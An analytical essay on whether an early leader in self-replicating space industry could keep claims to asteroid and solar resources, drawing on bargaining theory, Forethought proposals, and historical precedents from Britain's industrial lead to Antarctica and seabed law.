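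A leader that relied on the extraction rule alone would also own very little. After 40 years of annual doubling in the asteroid belt, it would have good title only to the material it had already dug up, which is one part in 22,000 of the belt. It could hold the rest only with its rivals' consent or by force.

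## What bargaining theory says about rivals accepting a claim

Rivals may accept a claim even when no court can make them. Animals settle most disputes over territory without a serious fight, and part of the explanation applies to countries too.

### Why possession can settle a dispute

The biologist John Maynard Smith explained this in the 1970s with the hawk-dove game, in which two players want the same prize. A hawk fights for it, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser is injured. Maynard Smith added a strategy that can be called "owner keeps", in which a player fights if it was there first and gives way if it was not.

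The table shows average payoffs to the player in the left-hand column when the prize is worth 20, losing a fight subtracts 60, and each player is the owner half the time.

| Strategy | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against "owner keeps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Dove | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Owner keeps | −10 | 15 | 10 |

Once everyone else follows the rule "owner keeps", a player who always fights averages 0, one who always gives way averages 5, and one who follows the rule averages 10. Nobody has to enforce the rule, because breaking it leaves a player worse off. "Newcomer takes" would work equally well in the game, since the players only need some sign that they all read the same way. A leader will therefore try to make first possession that sign, and laggards will prefer something like equal shares.

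The rule weakens when the prize is worth more than the damage from losing a fight. A latecomer who attacks an owner gets, on average, half the prize minus half that damage, which is −20 in the table but would be +20 if the prize were worth 100. In the solar system, the prize grows with industry, while the damage from a war on Earth stays roughly the same. Rivals who would never go to war over one crater might therefore do so over most of the Sun's output.

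How much a rival would risk depends on what it expects to lose by giving way and on its chance of winning a war. A rival left with 1% of the Sun's output would still be extremely rich, so it seems to have little reason to start a nuclear war. It would have much more reason if it expected the leader to use the other 99% to end its independence. But a latecomer with a 10% chance of winning should expect to gain from an attack only if it would gain more than nine times as much by winning as it would lose by being defeated. The leader's claims therefore get safer as its industry grows and the rival's chance of winning falls.

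Unclear ownership is a separate danger, because two players who both think they own the prize will both fight. If this happens in more than a fifth of encounters, the payoffs in the table make always giving way better than following the rule. If players then start always giving way, anyone who always fights will benefit.

Nick Davies, another biologist, reported an experiment on this in 1978 with male speckled wood butterflies, which hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. An intruder usually leaves after a few seconds, but when Davies got two males to settle in one patch without noticing each other, their contest lasted about ten times as long. Later researchers doubted that a convention explains why the owner usually wins, since a butterfly that has been sitting in the sun is warmer and may fly better. A leader in space would likewise have both the advantage of being the owner and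 the added strength from the sunlight it had taken.

A working factory clearly marks its site, but the leader would have to mark untouched rock some other way, such as with beacons. Rivals would have little reason to treat a beacon as possession, especially under a treaty that denies title even to states that occupy the ground. The leader could make enough beacons early in its expansion, however. The asteroid belt has more than a million bodies over a kilometre wide, and a 100-kilogram beacon for each would weigh about 100,000 tonnes in total. A 100-tonne seed could grow to that mass in ten doublings, 44 doublings before it could use up the belt.

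Competing sets of rules would add to the confusion. In 2022 China created a joint space committee with the other BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, thinks the committee could come to compete with the Artemis Accords. Two companies following different blocs' rules could then each sincerely believe they owned the same asteroid. The convention will therefore probably protect factories and the ground around them, but not a reserve the leader plans to use decades later.

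### Why a rival might fight when both sides would lose

War destroys wealth, so some division of the prize should always leave both sides better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot make a binding promise not to exploit that strength. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), attributed the danger of war to large, rapid shifts in power.

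Suppose the solar system's resources are worth 100, and a rival would have a 40% chance of winning a war for them today. Each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 40 − 10 = 30 to the rival and 60 − 10 = 50 to the leader, so both would prefer a split that gives the rival 35 and the leader 65. But the leader can't hand over asteroids that nobody has reached. For now it can give the rival only money, technology or territory on Earth, worth at most 5, and promise the rest. By the time the promise is due, the rival has less than 1% of the combined strength and can't make the leader keep it.

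| Outcome | Rival gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 30 | 50 |
| A 35/65 split that both sides keep | 35 | 65 |
| The leader pays 5 now and later takes everything | 5 | 95 |

A rival that expects the bottom row will choose war, even though both sides would do better with the split.

If war cost each side more than 35, the rival would do better to accept the 5. A full nuclear war would surely cost that much. But a rival could instead attack a single seed factory, which would take few resources to destroy, so the main cost would be the risk of escalation. If the strike carried a 10% risk of a war that cost each side 100, the expected cost to each side would be 10, as in the example.

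A shorter doubling time makes the commitment problem worse because the leader has less time to compensate the rival as power shifts. The next table assumes that military strength follows industrial size and that the leader's industry keeps doubling while the rival's does not grow.

| Doubling time | Rival's share of strength after one year | Time until it falls below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 37% | 30 years |
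| 1 year | 25% | 6 years |
| 3 months | 4% | 18 months |
| 1 month | 0.02% | 6 months |

If the leader can pay at most 5 a year, the rival will wait another year only if it expects to lose no more than five percentage points by waiting. It loses about three at a five-year doubling time, so the leader can keep buying it off, but at a one-year doubling time it loses 15, which is more than the leader can make up. The break-even doubling time is a little over three years, and the published estimates for automated industry are all about three years or less. The payment of 5 is arbitrary, though, and a richer or more generous leader could keep the peace even if growth were faster.

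The rival could also stop the shift in power by building its own industry instead of fighting. Preventive war appeals mainly to a country that can't do that, and most countries without rockets or advanced AI are also too weak to attack. Russia is the obvious exception, because it has a large nuclear arsenal but only a small share of the world's launches and advanced AI.

### Not knowing who is ahead

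Uncertainty about relative strength can prevent a deal. If each side in the example thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each values war at 55, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Fearon stressed that governments have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. A leader building self-replicating industry would want to hide its progress from anyone who might attack. A rival that understood this might suspect an ordinary mining company of secretly building such industry.

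William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest one remedy in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Each side could let an AI negotiator see its secrets, and the negotiators would output only the agreed deal and forget everything else. That could work for secrets about capability, although each government would need to be sure that the other's negotiator had forgotten them.

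Uncertainty about who will win can also make a deal easier to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever won the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They reason that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of them.

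Suppose each tenfold increase in energy adds one equal step in value, starting from the sunlight that reaches Earth. A guaranteed fifth of the Sun's output is then worth 8.6 steps, and all of it is worth 9.3. A 20% chance of getting all of it, with no gain otherwise, is worth only 1.9 steps on average. A government that valued energy in direct proportion to the amount would be indifferent between the guaranteed fifth and the gamble, and one that cared above all about beating its rival might take the gamble.

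MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the winner will lose its incentive to share once it knows it has won. Some of the uncertainty about who will win in space is already gone, because one American company carries about 80% of the world's cargo to orbit, but it is still unknown who will have the best factories.

### If rivals see it coming

Davidson notes in his Forethought essay that rivals that saw the danger might refuse to let the leader take more than its share of world output. In the war example, both sides prefer a split that gives the rival a proportional 40% to fighting. The rival has to make this demand while it still has the means to threaten the leader.

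A group of rivals would find this harder than a single rival would. Suppose four countries each have 10% of the strength, and blocking the leader would save each of them resources worth 10. If the country that acts must take the whole loss of 10 itself, it gains nothing, so each will wait for another to act first. The leader could also offer one of them a private deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more likely to intervene in time if an exclusive grab clearly broke international law. A clear rule would help even without a court, because all four would know when to act together.

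Davidson replies that the leader might credibly commit not to infringe other countries' sovereignty. The leader could then keep most of space while its rivals stayed safe on Earth. It would give up very little by keeping the promise, since so little of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. Even a promise to leave rivals a fifth of the Sun's output would lower the leader by only a tenth of a step on the scale above.

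A leader would give up little by keeping its word, which is a fairly good reason to think it might. This doesn't guarantee that the promise would hold, because the leader might want to eliminate a possible future threat rather than gain energy, and its successors would have to keep the promise for as long as the imbalance lasted. Davidson leaves open how the leader could make the commitment credible.

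### What could make a promise credible

Inspection would let a rival discover a breach in time to respond. One model is the AI treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the premature development of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve large training runs, and a joint body could pause any run that alarmed it.

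Inspectors at a lunar factory could count machines in a similar way, but they would have to visit often. If visits were six months apart, an industry that doubles every year would grow by 41% between them, and one that doubles every month would grow 64-fold. Reaching the asteroid belt takes a year or more, so inspectors or their instruments would have to stay there. They would also need a physical way to stop the machines.

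A rival could hold the leader to an agreement by controlling a part that the leader's factories can't make. MacAskill notes in a Forethought essay that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential or nearly essential parts of the chip supply chain, and that new chip plants are slow to build. He expects this to give those countries considerable bargaining power early on. In space, a rival that supplied the leader's processors could stop deliveries after a breach, but it would lose this power once the leader could make its own.

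The leader's cities would remain vulnerable to its rivals' missiles for longer. But a government's threat to destroy those cities is much easier to believe if it is about to lose its country than if it is about to lose an asteroid. The ability to destroy each other's cities therefore supports Davidson's promise of sovereignty better than it supports a promise to share resources.

Shared ownership would give a rival part of the industry itself. A 40% stake in a space company would be worth little if the leader could cancel it, so the rival would need its own staff and control codes at 40% of the factories. To take back the rival's share, the leader would then have to seize those factories by force, at least at first.

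In most agreements, staged transfers let each side test the other before handing over more. Self-replicating industry allows a simpler arrangement, because equipment of the same design grows at the same rate and the ratio between the two sides stays constant. If the leader keeps 100 tonnes of equipment at the start and gives its rival 67 tonnes of the same design that day, the rival holds 40% of the total without any further transfers. If the leader waited seven doublings, the rival would need about 8,500 tonnes for the same share.

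Giving the rival the equipment seems the best answer to the commitment problem, since the rival no longer has to trust the leader's future goodwill. But the leader has to give away its technology, and the rival might improve it and grow faster. The leader would have a selfish reason to make the offer only if it took the threat of early attack seriously, because otherwise it could expect to keep nearly everything.

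### Proposals for dividing or delaying claims

Most of the proposals come from MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, who present them as early ideas. The table shows what each would cover and how others could detect a breach.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | How others would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure gives no title | States that accept this reading of the Outer Space Treaty, and companies through them | The leader turns away landings or defends a site |
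| Limits that begin at an agreed trigger | Signatories, or one leading country by its own decision | Counts of launches, power stations and machines in space |
| Interim agreements | Members of a joint body | Members' own staff and accounts |
| Consent for missions beyond the solar system | States that adopt the clause | Telescopes might spot a launch, but nobody could recall the probe |
| A bargain between the United States and China | Two governments and the companies they control | Inspection, and tracking of chips and launches |

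In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests promoting a reading of the Outer Space Treaty that makes "seizers keepers", keeping whatever you grab, clearly illegal. States would first have to agree on that reading, and The Space Review says members of the UN's working group hold "entirely different views" on the use of space resources. An agreement among allies alone would not be enough, as the Stimson Center says of the Artemis Accords.

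In the hawk-dove game, if possession no longer settles who should give way, the players will fight more often unless they have another way to decide. The ban on seizure is therefore probably safe only alongside MacAskill's other proposal, which is to work out an alternative way to allocate space resources in case the present rules break down. After a large shift in power, the leader could ignore both the ban and the alternative.

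Another approach is to delay the rush to claim space resources. In an essay, MacAskill suggests restrictions that would start only once an intelligence explosion had begun, meaning very rapid progress in AI driven by AI itself, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may accept limits more easily if they don't apply yet, but the trigger needs careful wording. Common estimates put the space economy at about $600 billion, already about 0.5% of world output, and nearly all of it is satellite services and equipment, so growth in satellite internet could trigger a rule meant for asteroid mining.

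A trigger that counted only industry in space would leave some time to act. That industry would have to double 6.6 times to grow from 1% of the Earth's economy to parity, which would take between six and seven years if it doubled annually. If it doubled monthly, governments would have less than seven months to apply limits to an actor about to become stronger than they were.

MacAskill also suggests that the United States could limit how many power stations it builds each year and invite China to do the same. He describes this as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each side gains by cheating once but loses the other's cooperation afterwards. Industrial growth is easier to see than progress in software, so cheating would be easier to detect. But the threat of losing cooperation deters cheating only if the cheater will still need that cooperation. If nobody notices for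 three months, the cheater's industry grows by 19% if it doubles every year, but becomes eight times as large if it doubles every month.

Interim agreements have a precedent in Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under temporary terms. Negotiations on permanent terms started in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. They also led to American concessions. The American member began with 61% of the ownership, and the permanent agreements limited any member to 40% of the votes.

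But the bargaining power of Intelsat's other members was growing, because they were sending more traffic and some were planning their own satellites. In a race to industrialise space, delay would instead strengthen the leader. During the nine years Intelsat needed, an industry that doubled annually would grow 512-fold, and the leader could then dictate the permanent terms. MacAskill mentions that an agreement could expire after a set amount of computation rather than a number of years. Similarly, an agreement on space industry could be renegotiated each time the industry grew tenfold, before the leader gained too much bargaining power.

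He expects little resistance to a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or owns anything there. Another version would allow only missions that others had verified as scientific. Governments could agree to this without giving up much, because none of them is planning to settle another star.

The owner of a large Dyson swarm might also need only a small share of its energy to break the rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the minimum energy needed to send 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. One probe would need about as much energy as humanity now uses in eight hours. Nobody could catch a probe after launch, so the rule would depend on watching whoever had the energy to launch one.

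A bargain between the United States and China would involve fewer parties and could include ways to enforce it. In a Forethought podcast, Parrack and Davidson discuss why launch dominance and early advantages in space could shape such a deal even if no space race happens. Bargaining theory offers a reason: neither side will accept less than it expects to get without a deal. If both governments believed that a race would give the United States 80% of the solar system, Washington would not settle for half.

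China might have a lead in industry on Earth that offsets a rival's lead in space. Each country would then need the other's restraint in one of the two places, which would make a deal easier to reach and to keep. The deal would still leave out Russia, India and Europe, and it would bind private companies only as far as their own governments controlled them. If one country later pulled ahead both on Earth and in space, it would have less reason to comply.

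Countries could also wait until the stakes were obvious and then negotiate quickly. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes an international convention at the start of an intelligence explosion. Countries that verifiably paused AI development could send delegates, who would draft treaties on several subjects, including newly accessible resources in space. The chance to help draft these treaties would give countries that feared falling behind an incentive to pause. That incentive would be weakest for a leader confident of winning without a treaty, even though the convention would most need that country to take part.

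### Whether to wait for advanced AI

Some people think work on rules for space should wait, a view MacAskill and Moorhouse describe and then answer. They argue that rules about asteroids won't matter if superintelligence escapes human control, and that if it does what people want, it can design better rules than anyone could write today. Rules written now may also be wrong, because nobody knows what the machines will be able to do, who will own them or what people will want from space.

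A related objection is that if advanced AI makes today's inequalities permanent, it will do so for armies, wealth and political systems as well as for asteroids, and those matter sooner. Working on AI itself would then make more sense than perfecting the law of one distant industry. This is a good reason to put most effort elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a small effort on space would be wasted.

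MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some opportunities will close before superintelligence can help. Treaties take years to negotiate, and AI may not shorten that much. Early rules can also last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. Advanced AI might be able to run factories before governments trust its political advice, or its owners might not want advice about sharing.

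The argument for agreeing before anyone knows the winner is more convincing in theory than in practice. MacAskill himself says that governments don't discuss these proposals seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. He expects them to start perhaps only a few years before settlement begins. By then they may have a good idea of who will win, so they may never care about the outcome while they are still uncertain about it.

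Uncertainty about the right rules is a reason to delay a detailed division of the solar system, but it is a weaker reason to delay inspection rights or a rival's access to its own seed. Both would be useful under almost any later division, and the rival's power to obtain them shrinks as the leader grows. If the leader's industry doubles annually while the rival's stands still, the rival's share of their combined strength would fall from 40% to 2% in five years.

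## What earlier industrial leads and land claims show

Britain industrialised decades before anyone else, the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and Spain reached the Americas a century before its rivals founded lasting colonies there. None stayed ahead permanently. But most of these leads were short when measured in economic doubling times, because economies took decades or centuries to double.

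### Britain's share of the world economy

Davidson cites an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output as a precedent for AI lifting the United States or China above half. That rise can be checked against Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*.

| Year | UK share of world output | UK share of Western European output |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 6% |
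| 1700 | 2.9% | 13% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 22% |
| 1870 | 9.1% | 27% |
| 1913 | 8.3% | 25% |
| 1998 | 3.3% | 16% |

The share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1870, though the figure for 1500 is a rough reconstruction. Much of that rise came before there were any steam-powered factories, and the share only tripled between 1700 and 1870.

Davidson's argument depends heavily on the choice of dates. After 1700, Britain's output grew only 3.4-fold relative to the rest of the world's, which is the comparison his footnotes for Forethought use. A gain of that size would give the United States 53% of world output instead of 73%, and China 46% instead of two-thirds. Under Davidson's growth equation, a country that starts with 53% needs nearly ten doublings to reach 99%, while one that starts with 73% needs about six. AI may well raise output more than steam did, but British history supports only a 3.4-fold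 gain.

Even at its peak, Britain was a small part of the world economy, and in 1870 China and India each still produced more. Its share of world manufacturing grew much larger. According to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, that share rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, while China's fell from 32.8% to 12.5%.

British industrial output grew about 19-fold between the 1780s and about 1890, according to an index from Fordham University, doubling on average every 25 years. If a single rival had started a century later from the same level of output and grown at the same pace, Britain would have had 95% of their combined output. Britain's actual share of world manufacturing never reached a quarter, because other countries already made a great deal by hand, and those that copied British methods then grew faster than Britain.

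The blog post *Britain Was Too Small* argues that the real leader was Western Europe as a whole, and that Britain gained little on its neighbours. But in Maddison's figures, Britain's share of Western Europe's total output doubled between 1700 and 1870. The post's point about trade is better. It quotes an estimate that, without the foreign markets that British military power helped to open, British income per person would have risen by only 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s, instead of 45%. Britain therefore could not have pulled ahead without foreign trade, and its customers were also the people best placed to learn from it.

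### How Britain lost its lead in iron and steel

Official figures from UK Parliament's *Pig iron output* show how quickly the lead in heavy industry disappeared. Output is in millions of tons.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany and Luxembourg | British share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 42% |
| 1890 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 29% |
| 1900 | 9.0 | 13.8 | 8.4 | 22% |
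| 1905 | 9.6 | 23.0 | 10.7 | 18% |

American pig iron production doubled in each decade from 1860 to 1890, according to the economist Frank Taussig's *Some Aspects of the Tariff Question*. The United States overtook Britain in steel production in 1886, and Germany did so in 1893. British steel output still more than doubled between 1890 and 1913, from 3.6 to 7.7 million tons, according to FRED's *Steel Production for Great Britain*, but by 1913 Germany made more than twice as much and the United States about four times as much. Britain had also gone from the world market's main supplier of iron and steel to a major importer of steel, as Robert Allen describes in *International Competition in Iron and Steel, 1850–1913*.

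British inventors had helped make this possible. Henry Bessemer's converter made steel cheap from the 1850s, but it needed ore with little phosphorus. In the 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and his cousin found a way to remove the phosphorus. This mattered most to Germany, which had just annexed large deposits of high-phosphorus ore in Lorraine. German firms were using the process by the end of 1879.

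The same pattern appears across industry. Indices by the economist W. Arthur Lewis, reproduced by the University of Toronto, imply that industrial output doubled every 35 years in Britain, 16 in Germany and 14 in the United States between the early 1870s and the eve of the First World War. *British Economic Growth and Development* says other countries were bound to grow faster after 1870 while they caught up. It attributes most of the overtaking to workers leaving farms and to changes in services, with little change in relative productivity within manufacturing. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* gives factories a larger role, reporting that American industrial workers were already 50% more productive than British ones in 1870 and twice as productive by the First World War.

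On either account, Britain remained the larger producer for some years after it stopped being the more productive one. Population size also mattered a lot. In Paul Bairoch's index of industrial output per person, as given by Macmillan, Britain still led the United States by 100 to 69 in 1900. But the United States had nearly twice as many people, so it was already the larger manufacturer.

### The atomic monopoly

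The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The American stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949, doubling every eight or nine months, which is about the pace engineers have projected for factories on the Moon. At the time of the Soviet test, the United States had more than 99% of the world's atomic bombs, but this did not let it dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

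Some American officers and a few public figures wanted to destroy the Soviet programme before it succeeded. President Truman never tried, and he had several reasons not to.

- For most of the period the arsenal was too small. In 1947 it held 13 bombs, stored in parts that took a team of specialists about two days to assemble.

- Bombing might not have won the war. In 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and would not by itself bring surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

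- There seemed to be no hurry. Weeks before the Soviet test, American intelligence still thought that the most likely date for it was 1953.

- An unprovoked atomic attack on a recent ally would have horrified the American public and its allies, and Truman himself regarded the bomb as a weapon of last resort.

In 1946 the United States also proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous atomic work, and offered to give up its own bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither government trusted the other's promises enough to make itself vulnerable, and the talks failed.

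Spies gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. As with reusable rockets, the hardware took longer to copy than the idea. The Soviets needed four years, largely because they had to find uranium and build reactors.

This is a single case that lasted only four years, so it is modest evidence that a future leader would show the same restraint. Truman's government thought it had more time than it did. A government that knew exactly when its advantage would end, and had enough weapons to exploit that advantage, might have decided differently.

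The US nuclear monopoly is also weak evidence about much larger gaps in technology, because in 1949 the United States was four years ahead in one weapon and behind in ground forces. In the comments on the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo argues that a lead of 20 years, or perhaps 40, in military technology would have let a small country like Israel beat one like the United States. If AI made progress 100 times faster, he says, a six-month lead would be like a 50-year one.

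A nuclear arsenal also differs from an industry because bombs don't make more bombs, and each extra bomb adds less deterrence. The Soviet Union could deter an attack long before its stockpile overtook the American one in the late 1970s.

### Companies that enter a market first

Business researchers have far more cases to study. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, reviewed the theory and evidence and found three main advantages. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology through experience, research and patents, and it can take scarce assets before competitors do. Its customers may also find it expensive or difficult to switch to a later brand.

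They also found four advantages for latecomers. A latecomer can learn from research that the pioneer paid for and wait to see which designs and markets succeed. New technology may give it another way in, and an established firm may be slow to change. Nearly all of this applies to industry in space. Polar ridges and good orbits are scarce assets, and a laggard could copy a factory design that took the leader years of failed attempts. Only switching costs, which discourage customers from changing suppliers, have no obvious counterpart, because claiming an asteroid doesn't require winning a customer.

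The evidence on whether first movers or later entrants usually win depends heavily on how researchers choose their samples. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) covers about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Golder and Tellis used 450 articles and 125 books, written at the time where possible, to identify the first firm to sell each product. Their main statistics cover 36 categories: 17 fairly recent consumer goods, 12 from a magazine's list of long-lived brands, and seven with a famous pioneer. The last two groups should have made pioneers look unusually successful.

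Even so, 47% of the pioneers had failed, and only 11% still led their markets. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer had led for five years. Pioneers of durable goods failed more than twice as often as other pioneers, probably because their technology changed faster.

Pioneers had an average market share of 10%, while earlier studies had found about 30%. Much of the difference comes from leaving out the dead. Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed and had no share at all, and the other 19 averaged 19%. Counting everyone gives

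(19 × 19% + 17 × 0%) / 36 = 10%

A study that includes only survivors therefore nearly doubles the apparent reward for going first. It can also mistake a follower for the pioneer. One widely used database let firms classify themselves, and 52% claimed to be pioneers. Another study listed Miller Lite as the first light beer, although a forgotten brand, Trommer's Red Letter, had come out 14 years earlier. When the pioneer fails, a successful follower gets the credit for being first, and its sales then count as evidence of a first-mover advantage. Lieberman himself became perhaps the field's loudest sceptic, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip on entrepreneurs*.

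Golder and Tellis later found that the most successful firms were usually early but not first. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that these "early leaders" entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, rarely failed, and had almost three times the pioneers' market share. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers do worst where later entrants benefit most from newer technology.

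A first seed factory would use new and fast-changing technology, so it could easily fail, and its rivals would learn from the failure. But if it succeeded and its industry doubled every year, a rival starting 13 years later would face a leader about 8,000 times its original size. The market studies therefore help in judging whether the first attempt will work, but they are poor evidence about what happens after an attempt succeeds.

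### A line across the Atlantic

In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which gave Spain newly found lands outside Europe that lay west of a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, and gave Portugal those to the east. They did not consult the tens of millions of people who already lived in the Americas. European diseases, war and forced labour killed most of these people over the next century and a half. In Maddison's figures, Mexico's output fell by nearly two-thirds between 1500 and 1600.

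The treaty reduced conflict between Spain and Portugal, but France, England and the Netherlands had not signed it and ignored it. Spain destroyed a French colony in Florida in 1565, but it could not guard the whole coast, and between 1607 and 1624 its three rivals founded lasting settlements in North America. In 1670 Spain recognised the colonies England then held. Portuguese settlers also crossed the treaty line and pushed far into the interior of Brazil, and in 1750 Spain accepted most of what they had taken.

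Spain had a head start of more than a century, which was still too short to fill two continents. By Maddison's figures, its output grew by only 56% between 1500 and 1600, about two-thirds of a doubling. In the exponential model, that lead gives a 61% share against an equal rival. Spain kept what it had occupied, above all Mexico and Peru, for about three centuries, until people living in the colonies won independence.

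### Occupation in Africa

At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments and the United States agreed on a stricter test for new claims on the African coast. A country had to notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights, a requirement known as effective occupation. Africans already lived in and governed these lands, but no African government took part. European powers controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914.

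In the 1890s, arriving first was not enough for Portugal or France to keep African territory from Britain. Portugal had been on the African coast for four centuries and claimed the land between Angola and Mozambique, where it had very few people. In 1890 Britain ordered Portugal to withdraw, and it did. In 1898 about 150 men under French command reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, two months before a British-led force ten times as large, but France withdrew without a fight.

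The rule of effective occupation probably sped up the race, because a government that waited could lose its chance to claim land. A similar rule in space would favour the fastest-growing industry, as the ITU's deadlines for satellites do.

Kokotajlo uses colonial industry to answer Davidson's point that factories run by American AI might stand on German soil. He notes that Europeans built mines, plantations and railways in Africa and India, and that having these on their land did not give local people control of them. Davidson agrees that the comparison is "chilling" but points out that Germany could tax the factories, which is a good reply as long as Germany can defend itself. Colonised peoples could not tax or expel the owners until they regained their independence, which most African countries did between the 1950s and the 1970s. The colonial borders have mostly outlasted the empires because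 African governments agreed in 1964 to respect them.

### Antarctica

Antarctica is a closer match for the Moon because it had no inhabitants. Between 1908 and 1943 seven countries claimed parts of it, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay.

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It did not require any country to give up a claim or recognise another's. But while the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does there, including building a base, strengthens its claim to territory. The treaty also bans military activity and gives inspectors free access to every station.

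This freeze has lasted for more than 60 years, longer than most empires in Africa. But countries have had little incentive to break it, because mining in Antarctica would be extremely expensive and a separate 1991 agreement bans it. If mining there became profitable, the freeze would be much harder to maintain. A similar freeze on the Moon would face that pressure from the start if industry there could double every year.

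### From open seas to coastal zones

The Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius argued in 1609 that nobody could own the sea. His argument suited the Dutch East India Company, which wanted to trade where Portugal claimed a monopoly. For the next three centuries most governments accepted that a coastal state controlled only a narrow strip of water, often three miles wide, and that everything beyond was open.

That began to change when the resources became reachable. In 1945 the United States claimed the oil and minerals of its continental shelf, and Chile and Peru soon claimed the sea out to 200 miles. Iceland extended its fishing limits in steps, reaching 200 miles in 1975. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers. Iceland had only a few patrol boats, but it could threaten to close a NATO base that its allies badly wanted, and in 1976 Britain gave in. British crews lost their access even though they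 had fished those waters for centuries.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states control of resources within 200 nautical miles of their coasts. These zones cover over a third of the ocean. They have lasted because nearly every coastal state gains one, which gives each a reason to respect the others', and because states can patrol them from their own coasts.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind and puts its minerals under the International Seabed Authority. When a company from a rich country applies to explore for metal nodules, it normally has to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal value. The Authority then reserves one half for developing countries or for its own mining company. The applicant has a reason to divide the area fairly, since it doesn't choose which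 half it gets.

This arrangement could protect a latecomer from a leader's exponential growth. A rival seven doublings behind would get 0.8% of the asteroid belt under open competition, but 50% if half the belt were reserved for it, however late it arrived. But someone would have to enforce the reservation. The United States has never joined the convention. In April 2025, when the Authority had yet to license any commercial mine, President Trump ordered his officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction.

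### When claims lasted

The table puts the national leads on a common scale.

| Lead | Doublings | What it won | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| British industry, 1780s to about 1890 | 4.2, of industrial output | At its peak, 23% of world manufacturing | Larger countries copied it and grew faster |
| American atomic bombs, 1946 to 1949 | 4.2, of the stockpile | Over 99% of the world's bombs | The Soviet Union copied the design |
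| Spain in the Americas, 1500 to 1600 | 0.6, of output | The land it occupied | Rivals settled the rest, and colonies became independent |
| Britain in Africa, 1885 to 1914 | 0.8, of output | Much of the continent | Colonies became independent |

Occupying land was the best way to protect a claim to it, but only against rivals who were no stronger there. Portugal and France both gave up land they had reached first. Claims made only on paper restrained the countries that had agreed to them and almost nobody else. Recognition came late and usually confirmed what settlers or soldiers had already done. Agreements that restrained everyone lasted where countries expected little profit from breaking them, as in Antarctica, or where most governments had their own interests to protect, as with coastal zones.

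A handful of well-known cases can't establish a general law, and they are biased toward successes, as studies of surviving firms are. Spain's empire is famous because it lasted. Scotland's colony at Darien, in Panama, is easier to overlook because it collapsed in 1700, after less than two years, and left no lasting settlement.

The largest difference between earlier industrial leaders and self-replicating industry is that earlier leaders could not manufacture their own workforce. Britain could build steam engines much faster than it could raise engineers, and Spain never had enough settlers to fill the land it claimed. At Britain's pace of one doubling every 25 years, the 6.6 doublings needed for a 99% share would have taken more than 160 years, and rivals learned to make steel in much less time.

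Copying may also get faster, but it would have to speed up as much as growth does to keep leads from mattering more. The Soviet Union took four years to copy the atomic bomb, even with excellent spies and almost unlimited priority. A four-year lead gave Britain almost no advantage, but if industry doubled every year, the same lead over a rival growing at the same rate would give the leader 94% of their combined industry. If it doubled every three months, the leader would have over 99.99%.

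Many of the old claims also ended because the people who lived on the land took it back. Nobody lives on the asteroids, and a leader that mined them with machines might never face local resistance.
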